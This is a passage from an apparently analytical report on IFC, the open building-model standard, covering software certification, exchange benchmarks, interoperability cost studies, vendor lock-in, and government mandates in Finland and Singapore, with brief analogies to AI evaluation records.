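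Vectorworks (2023) says it was the first developer of architectural software to get an IFC4 export certificate, in 2019. It got the import certificate in July 2023, a decade after IFC4 was first released. BricsCAD received an export certificate in October 2024, according to DailyCADCAM's *Bricsys' BricsCAD Receives IFC4 Certification* (2024). These certificates cover the architectural reference exchange, so they don't guarantee that an engineer will receive a model fit for further editing.

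There may be no certified software yet for IFC 4.3, the current ISO standard. Nordic BIM's *IFC 4.3*, a page for the reseller's Archicad customers, warns that no program has a certificate for that version, even though Archicad 29 can read and write it. A program that can read and write a version may still not support all of it. In a forum thread started by the architect Martin Jan Rosa, a user in Finland complained that Archicad 29 lacked many of the new version's properties, so meeting Finnish requirements from January 2026 would take a lot of manual work.

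### Independent tests from 2012 to 2019

Most studies tested a few programs once, so it is hard to tell whether software was improving. Benghi and Greenwood ran tests in both 2012 and 2017 for *Constraints in Authoring BIM Components* (2018). They built a simple IFC model containing the main types of geometry found in libraries of reusable components such as doors.

In a 2012 test, 11 common BIM tools failed dramatically to process shapes as intended. The programs could represent the shapes, but their code for converting to and from IFC caused the failures. By 2017 the results were better, though some failures could still cause serious errors, especially when a designer imported library components into a project. So vendors can fix many of these problems without changing the IFC schema. The tests covered only geometry and can't show whether properties such as fire ratings survived conversion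 any better.

*Reference study of IFC software support* (Noardo, Krijnen and colleagues, 2021) describes the broadest test, the GeoBIM benchmark of 2019. The researchers published test files and asked volunteers to open them in software of their choice, answer questions about the result and export the model back to IFC. They then tested some programs themselves to fill gaps. They collected 43 reports on 33 software packages, although elsewhere they give the number of packages as 31.

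| Test building | IFC version | File size | Reports in which the file opened, out of 43 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Myran, a small two-floor building in Sweden | IFC2x3 | 27 MB | 40 |
| Savigliano, a medium-sized building in Italy | IFC4 | 22 MB | 25 |
| UpTown, a large tower in Rotterdam | IFC2x3 | 241 MB | 20 |

About 80% of the programs satisfactorily read what the objects were and how they related to one another. Only 30% correctly used the coordinates that place a building on the map. An official who wants to place the model in a digital map of the city would notice this error, but many architects would not, since they work in local coordinates.

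Export results were worse. Noardo and colleagues counted each type of entry in the original and re-exported files. For Myran, only two programs, both from the vendor ACCA, left every count unchanged. One is for estimating costs and the other is mainly a viewer, so they may have had less need to convert the building into their own structure. The original came from Revit, but Revit couldn't reproduce it, and its exports grew from 27 MB to 94 MB.

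The Savigliano model lost more. The copies exported from Allplan, AutoCAD Architecture and ArchiCAD had no windows and were missing the top of the building. BIMserver, which stores models centrally, preserved the model almost perfectly. The researchers couldn't analyse the exported copies of UpTown because their counting software crashed on files of that size.

Another test file contained 30 separate shapes, some deliberately invalid, such as a block with a negative height, which IFC forbids. Some programs imported invalid shapes without warning, and some software tries to repair them. Repairing a bad file is convenient for the person opening it, but the sender never learns that the export was faulty, and the next recipient's software may reject the file or repair it differently. Programs disagreed most about some of the invalid shapes, so the effect of breaking a rule depended on which program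 opened the file.

Noardo and colleagues found no clear connection between a program's certification and how well it performed in their benchmark. This is only weak evidence that certificates are worthless, because the benchmark didn't compare otherwise similar programs with and without certificates, and volunteers used different versions and settings.

The reliance on volunteer testers limits the other findings too. For most programs, all the testers rated themselves at the lowest of four levels of expertise. One person's ArchiCAD export contained only the building's signboard, while two others' exports appeared to contain the whole building. One Revit export was empty. Some of the failures were therefore probably due to user error or bad settings. The researchers checked surprising answers, and they point out that inexperienced people also use this software on real projects. That makes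 the results reasonable evidence of what a client is likely to receive, but weaker evidence of what the software can do, and the counts should not be used to rank vendors.

### Who should issue the certificates

Robert Amor, one of the Auckland researchers, thought part of the problem was who did the certifying. buildingSMART writes IFC, wants companies to adopt it and decides which products can carry its logo. Amor argued in *A Better BIM* that this creates at least the appearance of a conflict of interest. A body that wants many certified products has a reason not to make the test too hard.

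He proposed a separate non-profit certifier and gave examples from other industries. The US Product Data Association developed a certification programme in the late 1990s for STEP, the manufacturing standard from which IFC borrowed. In healthcare, a commission founded by three industry associations certified software, while a different organisation wrote the message standard. An independent certifier still needs funding, though. The healthcare commission received money from the government and from organisations that benefited from the software, whereas the US Product Data Association operated only until the end of 2006.

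Amor also wanted a free tool that anyone could use to check a file. An Australian healthcare laboratory already offered one, which listed errors, warnings and alerts. He suggested regional laboratories with all the major programs installed, where a vendor could test against its competitors' software at any time of year.

Users have complained about cost and secrecy. In the buildingSMART forum thread *bsI Software Certification and IFC4*, one user noticed that an update to Archicad 24 fixed many faults in its IFC export. Archicad's certificate dated from June 2019, a year before version 24 came out. buildingSMART's rules tie each certificate to a particular version, but its website listed only the product's name, so the user couldn't tell whether version 24 had a certificate.

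Another participant, Moult, called certification a "black box" that was extremely expensive to take part in. He said buildingSMART had certified IFC2x3 products with known problems, which it listed in public reports. He understood that IFC4 products had to pass every test, and that buildingSMART therefore published no list of faults. The first user wasn't sure this was the rule. If Moult is right, the newer test is stricter but in one respect less useful to customers. An engineer who knows a program mishandles curved walls can work around the problem, but a pass gives no warning of faults the test missed.

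buildingSMART has responded to this kind of criticism in several ways. Its *Certification details* page compares certification to car safety: the manufacturer tests the car, an inspector certifies it and users' organisations review it. On this view, nobody should expect a certificate to guarantee everything. But the comparison rather supports Amor, because the page describes car inspections by public authorities and accredited independent organisations, while buildingSMART inspects IFC software itself.

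buildingSMART has also come to accept Amor's idea of a free checker, and now runs a free online validation service that checks an uploaded IFC file against the standard. This helps with both cost and secrecy, since a client can test the file a designer delivered without relying on a certificate for the software. The service can't compare the file with the designer's original model, so if the export left out every window, the file may still be valid IFC.

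buildingSMART's German chapter has tried testing whole tasks. In its BIM Fit Check of 2025, which Safe Software's *IFC BIM Fit Check* describes, vendors showed an expert audience how their software handled two specific jobs, and received a digital badge afterwards. One job was placing a model in real-world coordinates, which most programs had failed to do in the GeoBIM benchmark. A live demonstration is easier to rehearse than an unseen test, but the audience can at least see whether the job gets done.

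### What the receiver needs tested

An engineer who receives an architect's file wants to know whether the building model will open intact in the engineer's own program. A certificate for the architect's export doesn't show whether the engineer's program can import the file correctly. A useful test would send models between different programs and check them in the receiving one.

How much information must survive re-export depends on what the file is for. Noardo and colleagues anticipate the objection that people mostly use IFC files for reference, so perhaps nobody should expect a perfect re-export. An engineer who only needs to route a duct around a wall can work with six faces in the right place, but getting only those faces back is a serious loss for a firm trying to move its projects to another vendor, so the two uses need separate certificates.

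Tests should weigh lost entries by importance rather than just count them, because a missing staircase matters more than a missing note about the author. Jabin, Dimyadi and Amor (2020), in *Classifying IFC Entities by Their Relative Importance for Accurate Interoperability Measurement*, argue that some differences are inevitable because no program's native format can map one-to-one onto IFC, and they propose ranking the types of entry by importance. The test files must also include the difficult cases. Lipman (2010), in *Developing Coverage Analysis for IFC Files*, describes software that measures whether a set of certification files covers all the concepts that need testing.

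Noardo and colleagues suggest adapting a method from STEP, in which the sending program records facts such as each object's volume and surface area with the file, and the receiving program recalculates them. Suppose a wall is 5 metres long, 3 metres high and 0.2 metres thick, with a window opening of 2 square metres. Its volume is 2.6 cubic metres. If the receiving program loses the opening, it will calculate 3 cubic metres and can warn the engineer. Checking geometry wouldn't detect a lost fire rating, so the software would also have to compare the important properties.

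Volunteers in the GeoBIM benchmark got very different results from the same program, so the certificate should name the software version and settings. It should also list known failures. The test should include faulty and incomplete files, to see whether the program reports the problem or silently fills the gap with a default value.

A certifier could test software for AI evaluation records in much the same way. It could run an evaluation with known settings and answers, pass only the record to a second program, and check that it recovers the same score and settings. If the record omitted a setting that affects the score, the second program should report it as missing instead of filling in a value.

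## Whether IFC reduced lock-in: costs, surveys and market behaviour

Faulty exports make it harder to leave a vendor, but IFC may still have weakened lock-in, since even an imperfect file might give a customer some bargaining power. A direct test would compare how often firms changed their main design program, what they paid for it and vendors' market shares before and after IFC came into use. Instead of measuring these, the studies people usually cite in favour of IFC estimate the cost of incompatible software or ask practitioners about it.

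### What incompatible software cost

The best-known estimate puts the cost of poor data exchange in US "capital facilities", a category that excludes housing, at $15.8 billion for 2002. It comes from *Cost Analysis of Inadequate Interoperability in the U.S. Capital Facilities Industry*, a study by Gallaher, O'Connor and colleagues for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Laakso and Kiviniemi equate this cost to 1–2% of the industry's annual revenue.

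*Ecosystem Interoperability for the Architecture, Engineering, Construction & Operations (AECO) Sector* (Doe, Kaur and colleagues, 2024) divides the total into mitigation, delay and avoidance costs. Mitigation costs include the time an engineer spends retyping an architect's data. Delay costs arise when staff sit idle waiting for a usable file. Avoidance costs include what a firm pays for translators so that its programs can exchange data.

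The study defined interoperability very broadly. According to NIST, it included data exchange within a single company's business systems as well as between firms. The study therefore counted the cost of a contractor's accounting program being unable to read its scheduling program's output, which a better format for walls and doors would not have fixed. This means the $15.8 billion figure is more than IFC could have saved, even in principle.

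Most of the cost also fell on people other than designers. Chapman's *Inadequate Interoperability* puts the share borne by architects and engineers at $1.2 billion, less than 8% of the total. Three other groups bore the remaining $14.6 billion. The firms that choose the design software therefore had relatively little to gain from insisting on better data exchange.

The total may, however, understate the costs it was meant to measure. NIST calls it very conservative, and ENR's *Study of Data Roadblocks Costs Tags Capital Facilities Industry* (2004) reports that some costs were outside the scope of the analysis. The same research firm had estimated the equivalent cost for the car industry at about 1.25% of the value of its shipments. The percentages for construction and cars have different bases, but they give little reason to think construction's costs were unusually high.

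The other common figure is 3.1% of a typical project's budget, or $310,000 on a $10 million building. It comes from a 2007 survey by McGraw-Hill Construction, a market research and publishing business. Extranet Evolution's *Software incompatibility bar to interoperability* (2007) reports that the survey covered a representative sample of 295 architects, engineers, contractors and owners. According to FacilitiesNet (2007), the 3.1% was the respondents' own estimate. Few firms are likely to keep the records needed to calculate it. When Doe and colleagues asked two practitioners what lost data cost them, the answer was "we haven't quantified that".

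These figures do not show that the cost rose between 2002 and 2007, because one is a share of revenue and the other a share of project budgets. Neither measures what IFC saved. IFC was already available in 2002, so the $15.8 billion covers losses that remained despite it. Estimating the savings would require repeating the same measurement later, or comparing similar projects with and without IFC.

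buildingSMART's UK and Ireland chapter has tried to make the case for savings. Rutland (2025), in *The Business Value of Adopting openData via Industry Foundation Classes (IFC)*, writes that property developers who require IFC can often cut change orders by 30–50%. Design teams are said to report spending up to 50% less time on cleaning up models. But Rutland leaves the quantified examples to a later project. Fewer change orders also wouldn't show that anyone had become freer to change vendor, and Rutland still lists software lock-in among the industry's main problems, 31 years after work on IFC began.

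### Four hundred programs

In 2012 Laakso and Kiviniemi found that people rarely used IFC on real projects, although leading programs had been certified for more than ten years. On most projects that relied on shared building models, all the participants used software from the same vendor or from compatible vendors. Van Berlo and colleagues report that more than 400 programs implemented IFC by 2026, about twice as many as buildingSMART's incomplete survey had listed in 2013.

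Proprietary exchange may still dominate even though the number of programs that support IFC has grown. An architect whose program can export IFC may still send the engineer a native file, because both use the same program and the native file keeps all the data. Laakso and Kiviniemi compare this to word processing, where free programs with open formats had existed for years but most users still treated one vendor's format as the standard.

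Many of the 400 programs may also do nothing to help a customer leave a design program such as Revit, Autodesk's main BIM program, because they work alongside it and can't replace it. To judge how much choice customers have, we would need to count only the programs that can be used to design a whole building, and find out how well each can take over another's models.

People probably use IFC more than they did in 2012. Van Berlo and colleagues describe it as widely adopted and list its common uses as coordination, transfer of design data, asset management, building permits and archiving. They don't say what share of exchanges use IFC.

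### Two practitioners in Brisbane

Doe and colleagues studied lock-in from the user's side. In late 2022 they surveyed and interviewed one manager at GHD, a global design consultancy, and one at DBM Vircon, a digital engineering firm. They held a focus group in March 2023. Two firms can't represent an industry, but the answers help explain why people who could use IFC may avoid it.

One suggestion for dealing with incompatible software was to buy everything from one vendor. An interviewee said that on a typical building project, people using the same vendor's products had no need to export IFC "unless it's a client requirement". Laakso and Kiviniemi had described much the same behaviour a decade earlier.

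In practice neither firm could stick to one vendor. One regularly used products from six or seven vendors, and the other from twelve or more. Doe and colleagues conclude that relying on a single vendor is unworkable on medium and large projects. That seems right, but these firms could still have been locked in, because a firm can depend on twelve vendors at once if each supplies a program that would be expensive to replace.

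The firms often got around part of the problem by exchanging geometry through IFC and keeping other data in a separate database, so that less of their data depended on the design program. Neither had used the Information Delivery Specification, buildingSMART's format for stating what a client wants.

The practitioners' main complaint was about online project stores, which the industry calls common data environments. Some vendors' programs work only with the vendor's own store, so a project ends up with several, and staff have to move data between them partly by hand. The practitioners also worried about finding old project data on "someone else's cloud" in 20 years' time. A file format can't solve these problems, because a vendor could export perfect IFC files and still control access to a customer's comments, earlier versions and approvals.

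### Switching costs under an open standard

The most direct measurement of lock-in under an open standard comes from computer networking. In *Can Vendors Influence Switching Costs and Compatibility*, Chen and Forman (2006) studied routers and network switches, the devices that direct data within and between office networks. The main vendors all used open standards such as Ethernet, so in theory customers could mix their devices freely.

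An earlier version of the research, Forman and Chen (2003), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs in the Market for Routers and Switches*, gives the details. The data consisted of more than 22,000 yearly records on American business sites from 1996 to 1998. Forman and Chen modelled the value of a vendor to a buyer as

*U* = *α* + *λZ* + *sI* + *ε*

where *α* is the vendor's general appeal, *Z* describes the buyer (its size and industry, for example), *I* records whether the buyer already has that vendor's equipment, and *ε* covers everything unobserved. The buyer picks the vendor with the highest *U*. The coefficient *s* is the advantage that a vendor gets from already being there, which Forman and Chen interpret as the cost of switching away.

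For routers, they estimated *s* at 1.28. In this type of model, that means already having a vendor's routers multiplies a buyer's odds of choosing that vendor again by *e*^1.28, or about 3.6. For an average buyer, this raised the chance of choosing 3Com from 11% to 31%, and of choosing Cisco, the market leader, from 72% to 90%.

The advantage also carried over between products. Owning Cisco's network switches raised the chance of buying a Cisco router from 72% to 94%. Buyers who wanted a switch and a router at once were about 60% more likely to choose a vendor that sold both than an otherwise identical vendor that sold only one.

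Vendors could keep these costs high without breaking the standard. They added proprietary enhancements that worked only between their own devices. Each vendor's equipment had its own management software and commands, so changing vendor meant retraining staff. Vendors also sold suites of products designed to work together. Three of Cisco's competitors formed a short-lived alliance to promote joint standards and test interoperability.

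An obvious objection to the estimates is that buyers may stay with Cisco because they like Cisco. Forman and Chen tried to address this by checking whether sites that had recently added more of a vendor's equipment became more likely to choose that vendor again, and found that they did. But a site that prefers Cisco would also tend to add more Cisco equipment, so the check doesn't fully separate preference from switching costs.

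The study found high switching costs in a market with open standards, which undermines the assumption that customers can leave easily once a standard exists. It can't show that the standards were useless, because switching costs might have been even higher without them. Customers were freest to change vendors when they were redesigning their networks anyway, as those buying network switches usually were. A buyer with 3Com routers had a 42% chance of choosing 3Com again when buying routers alone, but only a 26% chance when buying network switches at the same time.

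### The letters to Autodesk

Vendors of design software have the same opportunities, and Autodesk's customers have described some of them in public.

In July 2020, 17 architectural practices, including Zaha Hadid Architects and Grimshaw, wrote to Autodesk's chief executive, Andrew Anagnost. AEC Magazine printed the letter as *An open letter that reflects customer perspectives on Autodesk in 2020* (2020). It drew on a survey of practices that had paid Autodesk over $22 million in five years. They reported that costs had risen by up to 70%, and in some cases more, by the end of 2019, and most had dealt with at least five licensing models since 2015. They said they were paying more and using Revit less. They wanted better interoperability, "including IFC", and a replacement for Revit. Some practices contributed figures but withheld their names because they feared commercial reprisals.

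Autodesk (2020) replied within the month and admitted it had underinvested in Revit's architectural features. It promised more work on IFC4 certification and agreed that data "needs to be unlocked from native formats". It also listed upgrading to "industry collections", its bundles of programs, among the things that would naturally raise customers' costs over time.

Anagnost followed with a longer response, which The Architect's Newspaper printed in full in *Autodesk CEO Andrew Anagnost responds* (2020). He denied that anyone was paying close to 70% more for the same level of use. Under the old system, a customer bought a permanent licence and paid for yearly maintenance. Anagnost argued that a fair comparison must spread the licence price over three to five years, and that on this basis the 17 firms would have paid more under the old system. The two sides were partly measuring different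 things, since a firm's total bill can rise steeply if it adds users. But Anagnost conceded that over ten years the new system costs more for firms whose number of subscriptions stays steady.

He also calculated that Autodesk's software cost the 17 firms an average of 0.63% of their 2019 revenue. This is a reasonable answer to the complaint that software was taking up much of their profits, but it doesn't show that they could easily leave. At that rate, a practice with revenue of $10 million would pay Autodesk $63,000 a year. A 30% price rise would add about $19,000 a year, and the practice could easily spend more than that on retraining its architects and converting its projects. A vendor whose software is a small part of its customers' costs has more room to raise prices before they leave.

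Professional bodies in Denmark, Finland, Iceland and Norway, representing more than 14,000 architects, wrote a second letter in September 2022. Association of Consulting Architects in Norway's *Open Letter Andrew Anagnost, CEO Autodesk* (2022) gives examples of 30% annual price rises at a few months' notice and describes firms having to buy ever larger packages of software they didn't need. The associations wanted immediate improvements to Revit's IFC support, but thought an industry version of USD, an open format from the film studio Pixar, "would really make a difference". According to ENR's *Nordic Design Groups Push Autodesk for Revit Upgrades*, Autodesk pointed to more than 130 improvements based on customers' ideas and to a "more open Revit" through a partnership with the Open Design Alliance, a software consortium.

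These complaints fit Chen and Forman's account of bundling well, but fit less well with the idea that customers stay because a vendor's products work smoothly together. The Nordic associations called data exchange between Revit and Civil 3D, Autodesk's own program for landscape and infrastructure, "poor to say the least". Firms seem to have bought the bundles because of how Autodesk sold them, and still needed workarounds.

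People who sign open letters are not a random sample of customers, so their complaints are less telling than the fact that they were angry and hadn't left. They asked Autodesk to build a better Revit instead of announcing a move to a competitor. Perhaps no other program was good enough. AEC Magazine's *Autodesk Open Letter* suggests that the market lacked the normal range of alternatives. But lock-in could also explain the lack of alternatives, because few companies will spend years developing a rival to Revit if its users can't bring their projects with them.

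EFCA and ACE (2021), the European federations of engineering consultants and architects, said software suppliers had "something close to a de facto monopoly" and that even the largest firms were too small to resist their terms. FIEC, the European construction federation, asked the EU to act on competition and to require non-EU software services to provide interoperability and open access, as KHL's *FIEC* reports. These are customers' claims rather than a competition authority's findings. Still, after 20 years in which companies had been free to implement IFC, the industry's main associations did not think it had given them enough choice.

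### Reading, coordinating and editing

Whether IFC reduced lock-in depends on what a customer wants to do without the original vendor. The least demanding task is reading old data, as when a firm needs to look up a wall's fire rating ten years after cancelling its Revit subscription. IFC should help with this because its schema is public and anyone can write a program to read the file. That is mostly an inference from IFC's design, though van Berlo and colleagues report that people use IFC for archiving. One of the Brisbane practitioners thought that having years of old designs in IFC "might solve some problems", which suggests that firms don't always keep their designs in IFC.

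Old files can also be in a version that a firm's current software doesn't support. Small Business Standards' *IFC compatibility position paper* (2024), written on behalf of small European firms, warns that these firms may have to buy new software or re-enter data by hand when a public client asks for a different version of IFC. buildingSMART's efforts to keep the schema compatible help only if vendors support the versions their customers need.

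The evidence for IFC is strongest in coordination. An engineer who can open the architect's IFC file and route ducts around the walls no longer has to buy the architect's software to do this. The Brisbane firms worked this way with many vendors' products, and Autodesk's *BIM Interoperability* credits IFC with helping the expansion of Oslo Airport. Coordination still takes effort because programs treat coordinates differently. If all the models land in the same place, one practitioner said, "you give yourself a high five". IFC has probably reduced the pressure to buy whatever software a project partner uses, though none of these studies measured by how much.

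The evidence that IFC reduced lock-in is weakest for switching vendors in the middle of a project, which requires a customer to keep editing the same building model in a rival program. In software tests, programs repeatedly lost objects or turned them into shapes that are hard to edit, and buildingSMART never properly defined the exchange meant for this purpose. Even if the file transferred perfectly, the firm would still have to retrain its staff and replace its templates and add-ins. Autodesk's customers have remained dissatisfied, which is consistent with IFC having done little to make leaving easier.

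People who receive AI evaluation records mostly need to read and compare them, so IFC's weakness in editing matters less for those records. But if a customer has already built its software around one supplier's model, better records would do little to reduce the cost of switching to another.

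## What happened when owners and regulators required IFC

Most of the firms described so far were free to ignore IFC, and many did. Since 2007, some public clients and building authorities have required it. These requirements are natural experiments, which researchers didn't arrange but can learn from by comparing what happened before and after. They are fairly weak experiments because nobody exempted a comparable group of projects, and most of the reported results come from the bodies that made the rules.

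### Vendors and users waiting for each other

Laakso and Kiviniemi point out that adoption of IFC has two stages. Vendors must first implement it well enough, and only then can an architect judge whether exchanging models this way is worthwhile. But a vendor has little reason to spend money on its IFC code until customers ask for it, and customers rarely ask for something they have only seen work badly. Few projects then use IFC, so nobody can measure its benefits, and without measured benefits demand stays low. Developers also don't get the feedback they need to fix the faults.

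Suppose a vendor would have to spend $500,000 to repair its IFC export, and each architecture firm pays it $20,000 a year. The repair pays for itself within a year if it keeps 25 firms from leaving. No single firm can give the vendor that return, but a large client can, without buying any design software itself. If a government agency commissions a tenth of a country's buildings and announces that it will accept only IFC models, any firm that wants this work needs a program with a working export. Most firms would rather not train their staff on two main programs, so they will use the same one for their other projects too. The agency therefore influences many more software purchases than its share of construction would suggest.

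A requirement only works if the agency rejects bad files. If it accepts anything with the right file extension, vendors can satisfy their customers with a poor export. The agency also has to start before the software is good, so its early projects will suffer from the software's faults. It can limit the harm by asking for little at first, in line with the "useful minimum".

Laakso and Kiviniemi cite research by Taylor and Levitt, who followed three BIM applications in Finland and the United States. They found that changes several firms had to make together spread more easily where the same firms kept working with one another and someone could push the whole network to change. Taylor and Levitt thought Finland had both advantages and the United States had neither. Success in Finland is therefore limited evidence of what requiring IFC would do elsewhere.

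### The first public clients

Finland's public property owner, Senate Properties, published modelling requirements in 2007 that obliged designers to deliver their models in IFC. On 17 January 2008 it signed a joint statement with government clients from four other countries: the General Services Administration in the United States, DECA in Denmark, Statsbygg in Norway and the Rijksgebouwendienst in the Netherlands. They promised to support the use of IFC in public construction "to the extent legally and practically possible". They also offered their own building projects for trials, as far as their budgets and quality goals allowed, and invited other governments' agencies to sign.

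The statement let each agency decide what was practical, so it was closer to a forecast of demand than a mandate. It could still matter to vendors, who could now expect to spread the cost of better IFC support over five national markets. The offer of trial projects addressed another part of the loop, since someone had to use IFC on actual buildings before anyone could measure its benefits.

Statsbygg went further in 2009, when it held an international architectural competition for the National Museum in Oslo and accepted designs only in IFC. It received 237 entries, and Laakso and Kiviniemi call the competition a success. The competition shows that at least 237 entrants could produce an IFC file when a prestigious commission depended on it, even though certification was weak at the time. The number of entries doesn't show how many architects stayed away because of the rule, or how much data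 was lost in the exports. No entrant had to open another entrant's file.

Laakso and Kiviniemi think enthusiasm for IFC might have died out without growing demand from public bodies. This is plausible given how impatient the early members had become, but public bodies also did more than require IFC. Several joined buildingSMART, paid for projects, helped with technical development and reported problems, so it is hard to say how much their purchasing rules would have achieved without their money. Even with this support, IFC was still rare on real projects in 2012.

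### Singapore's three gateways

Singapore also began early, and by 2005 its regulators had an IFC-based portal, CORENET, that automated much of the checking of building plans. Its successor, CORENET X, had a soft launch in 2023 and mainly changes how agencies approve a building. Previously, the architect or engineer responsible for a submission dealt with each agency separately and had to reconcile their demands. According to a circular by the Building and Construction Authority (BCA, 2023), project teams would submit at three main stages, called gateways, and get one coordinated response at each.

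The same circular changed the file format for BIM submissions, which Singapore already required for new projects with a gross floor area of at least 5,000 square metres. These now had to use openBIM, which in practice means IFC+SG, a version of IFC 4 with additions for local regulations. The regulators care more about an object's data than about a realistic shape. For example, the CORENET X code of practice lets a designer draw a tree as a lollipop, provided the object carries the tree's girth, height and status.

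The government has changed the timetable twice. A 2023 CORENET X circular set the first dates. BCA's *Circular for updates to CORENET X implementation plan* replaced them with a phased schedule, and BCA announced the latest revision in *New study shows cost and manpower savings from Design for Maintainability measures* (2026).

| Plan | New projects that must use CORENET X | Projects already under way |
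| --- | --- | --- |
| First plan, 2023 | All, from April 2025 | From the first half of 2026 |
| Phased plan | 30,000 m² or more from October 2025, all from October 2026 | From October 2027 |
| July 2026 revision | 5,000 m² or more from October 2026 | May stay on the old system for now |

The July 2026 revision dropped the plan to make small projects follow the new approval process, but it released no new project from the requirement to use IFC. *Key Points to note for CORENET X submissions*, an annex to the phased plan, states that the BIM requirement applied only from 5,000 square metres. Smaller projects would have had to go through the new gateways, but without an IFC model. The IFC+SG requirement still expanded in October 2026 to new projects between 5,000 and 30,000 square metres, which until then could use the old system.

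BCA said it made the change because small projects involve fewer agencies and often smaller firms, so the costs of mandatory adoption "may outweigh the benefits". It gave no figures for either. Practitioners had raised similar concerns earlier. According to the agencies in *Construction demand to remain strong for 2025*, some firms had asked for more time to change their internal processes. Small consultancies might also have had too few projects to practise on while the system was voluntary.

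The new process requires consultants to do more work early in a project, but their contracts paid them on the old schedule, which could have led to a dispute over who pays for that work. CORENET X's *Refinements to the New Process* reports that the government moved the payment dates for public projects in December 2023. The associations of developers, architects and engineers issued new payment dates for private projects on 8 October 2025, a week after the first mandatory phase began. Smaller firms could apply for a grant to buy BIM software.

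The evidence on benefits comes from the government and predates the mandate. In *Speech by Minister Chee Hong Tat at The International Built Environment Week*, Chee (2025) said that over 50 projects involving 100 firms had used CORENET X since 2023, that 97% "can achieve" time savings of up to 20% on approvals, and that some projects had saved up to two months in total. "Up to 20%" sets no minimum, so some of the savings may have been very small. The early users were also volunteers, and probably better prepared than the average firm. Some had a financial motive, because developers who submitted through CORENET X could qualify for relief from a property tax, for which BCA (2025) extended the deadlines.

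A larger difficulty is that Singapore changed the process and the format together. Chee described a reduction from over 20 points of contact with regulators to three. If several agencies review a design at the same time and settle their disagreements before replying, the architect will save time even if they all use PDF drawings. Finding out what IFC contributed would require comparing projects that went through the same gateways with and without an IFC model. This may be possible because CORENET X accepts submissions without a model, though projects above and below 5,000 square metres differ in other ways.

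### Finland's choice of version

In Finland, the Ministry of the Environment's *Decree on the content of construction design models and regulatory inspections* has been in force since 1 January 2026. If a building permit application includes a model, the file must be IFC version 4.3.2.0 or later, follow the Reference View (the subset of IFC meant for one-way exchange), and use the STEP text format.

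The ministry's memo explaining these choices (Ympäristöministeriö, 2025) contains the most direct evidence of a mandate affecting vendors. The ministry consulted on a draft of the decree between December 2024 and February 2025 and received 58 responses. Some respondents warned that some of the software for designing, viewing and checking models didn't support IFC 4.3, but they still generally favoured the newer version because it could hold more detailed information. The ministry kept IFC 4.3 in the final decree, on the grounds that several vendors had added support while it was working on the text.

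This is what one would expect if a regulator had broken the adoption loop. Vendors learned that customers in one country would soon need a particular version, and support for that version appeared within months. The mandate may not have been the only cause, since vendors also had reason to add the current ISO version for customers who build roads and railways. Software can also "support" a version without handling it well. The ministry compares saving an IFC model to saving a PDF from a word processor, which is optimistic given the test results and the Finnish user's complaint about Archicad 29.

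The decree also lets applicants avoid IFC by providing a list of data in another machine-readable form instead of a model. Rakennusteollisuus RT (2026), the construction industry's federation, told its members that they could type this data into the municipality's permit system. This alternative requires less information in machine-readable form. An applicant with a model must describe building components such as walls in the file, whereas an applicant without one can leave most of that information in the drawings. A small practice that finds IFC troublesome can reasonably choose the alternative.

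The memo rules out vendors' closed formats in principle. This makes it hard for a proprietary format to become the usual way to apply for a permit in Finland, though not every applicant has to use the open one. The rule is gentler than Singapore's and probably suits small firms better. It also puts less pressure on vendors, because their customers can get a permit even if the IFC export fails.

The architects' association, SAFA, supported using models but thought the draft was too vague. In *Suomen Arkkitehtiliiton asiantuntijalausunto* (2025), it called the lack of standardised data content and structure the biggest obstacle to wider use, and asked the ministry to standardise how designers store the data. Naming a file format doesn't determine where in the file they store it. If one architect records the number of rooms as a property of the apartment and another as a property of the building,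 both files may be valid IFC, but the permit system will find the number in only one of them.

It is too early to measure the results. Municipalities are supposed to pass permit data on to Ryhti, a national register run by the Finnish Environment Institute, Syke. In Syke's *Kuntaseurannan tulokset 2025* (2025), a survey of municipalities, 1% of respondents were using Ryhti for building permits and about 30% considered themselves ready. Syke's *Ryhti info* (2026), a presentation from May, tentatively put the first use for building and permit data around the end of 2026. These figures don't measure the use of IFC, because a municipality can read an IFC file without Ryhti, but they suggest that designers had to supply structured data before most authorities were ready to make full use of it.

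### One standard with national additions

An architect who works in both Singapore and Finland needs two different exports of the same kind of building, because Singapore requires IFC 4 with its own additions and Finland requires IFC 4.3. Finland's data list includes the number of bicycle spaces and the category of any air-raid shelter, and the ministry's memo refers designers to national code lists for permitted values. In Singapore, CORENET X's *BIM Software Resources* tells Revit users to match the spelling and data type of each property to an official spreadsheet. A property with a slightly different name could be valid IFC but unusable by the receiving system.

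National additions therefore reduce the amount of work that a neutral format saves. If 20 countries each add their own fields, the developers or users of ten programs may have to set up 200 exports. These take much less work than 200 translators, since every country still uses the same definitions of walls and floors. But the work favours established vendors. Singapore's resource kit has templates and help for the main proprietary programs, and Trimble offered firms free help using its Tekla software with IFC+SG. A new vendor would have to provide its own templates and help before it could sell to a practice in Singapore.

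Countries have to make some local additions to IFC, because their building regulations differ and the standard can't contain them all. These additions do little harm if they only add facts that other software can ignore. The standard begins to split when two countries invent different names for the same fact, or when one gives an existing field a new meaning. buildingSMART could limit this by adopting the fields that several countries need, but regulators with their own deadlines may not wait for an international review.

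Mandates can also make a standard harder to change. Finland allows versions later than 4.3.2.0 but requires the STEP text format. A file in the layered format proposed for IFC5 would probably break that rule, so even if the new design were better, the ministry would have to amend the decree before applicants could use it. Software vendors and archives welcome this stability, and the ministry chose 4.3 partly because buildingSMART and ISO had said they would maintain it for a long time.

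### Delivery to a client and exchange between rivals

In all these cases, a supplier gives data to someone who can refuse the work. Statsbygg could reject a competition entry. Singapore's agencies said projects covered by the new rules "will not be accepted" through the old system. An applicant in Finland needs the permit before building. The supplier complies because it wants the commission or the approval, and the recipient isn't competing for either.

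Architects cannot require IFC files from one another in the same way. The 237 entrants in Oslo sent their designs to Statsbygg, and none had to give a model to a competing practice. The mandates also place no duty on software vendors. Autodesk has a commercial reason to make Revit export files that Singapore and Finland will accept, because its customers need them, but the mandates give it no reason to make Revit good at turning a rival's IFC file into an editable model. An architect can meet all of these mandates without switching from Revit, and better export removes one reason to switch.

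Delivery to a client can still lead indirectly to exchange between competitors. If the contract allows it, an owner who holds the IFC model of a building can give it to a different architect for the next renovation, even though the original architect might never have sent it to a competitor. How much the second architect gains depends on what the owner asked for. With only the Reference View file that Finland requires, the second architect would probably have to model much of the building again before changing the design.

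A regulator or large customer could use similar leverage to get evaluation records from an AI developer, as far as the developer's legal duties or contracts allow. Requiring developers to give their model weights to competitors would be a much bigger step, and no IFC mandate is a precedent for it.

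## Model weights: shared file formats and the reasons developers withhold files

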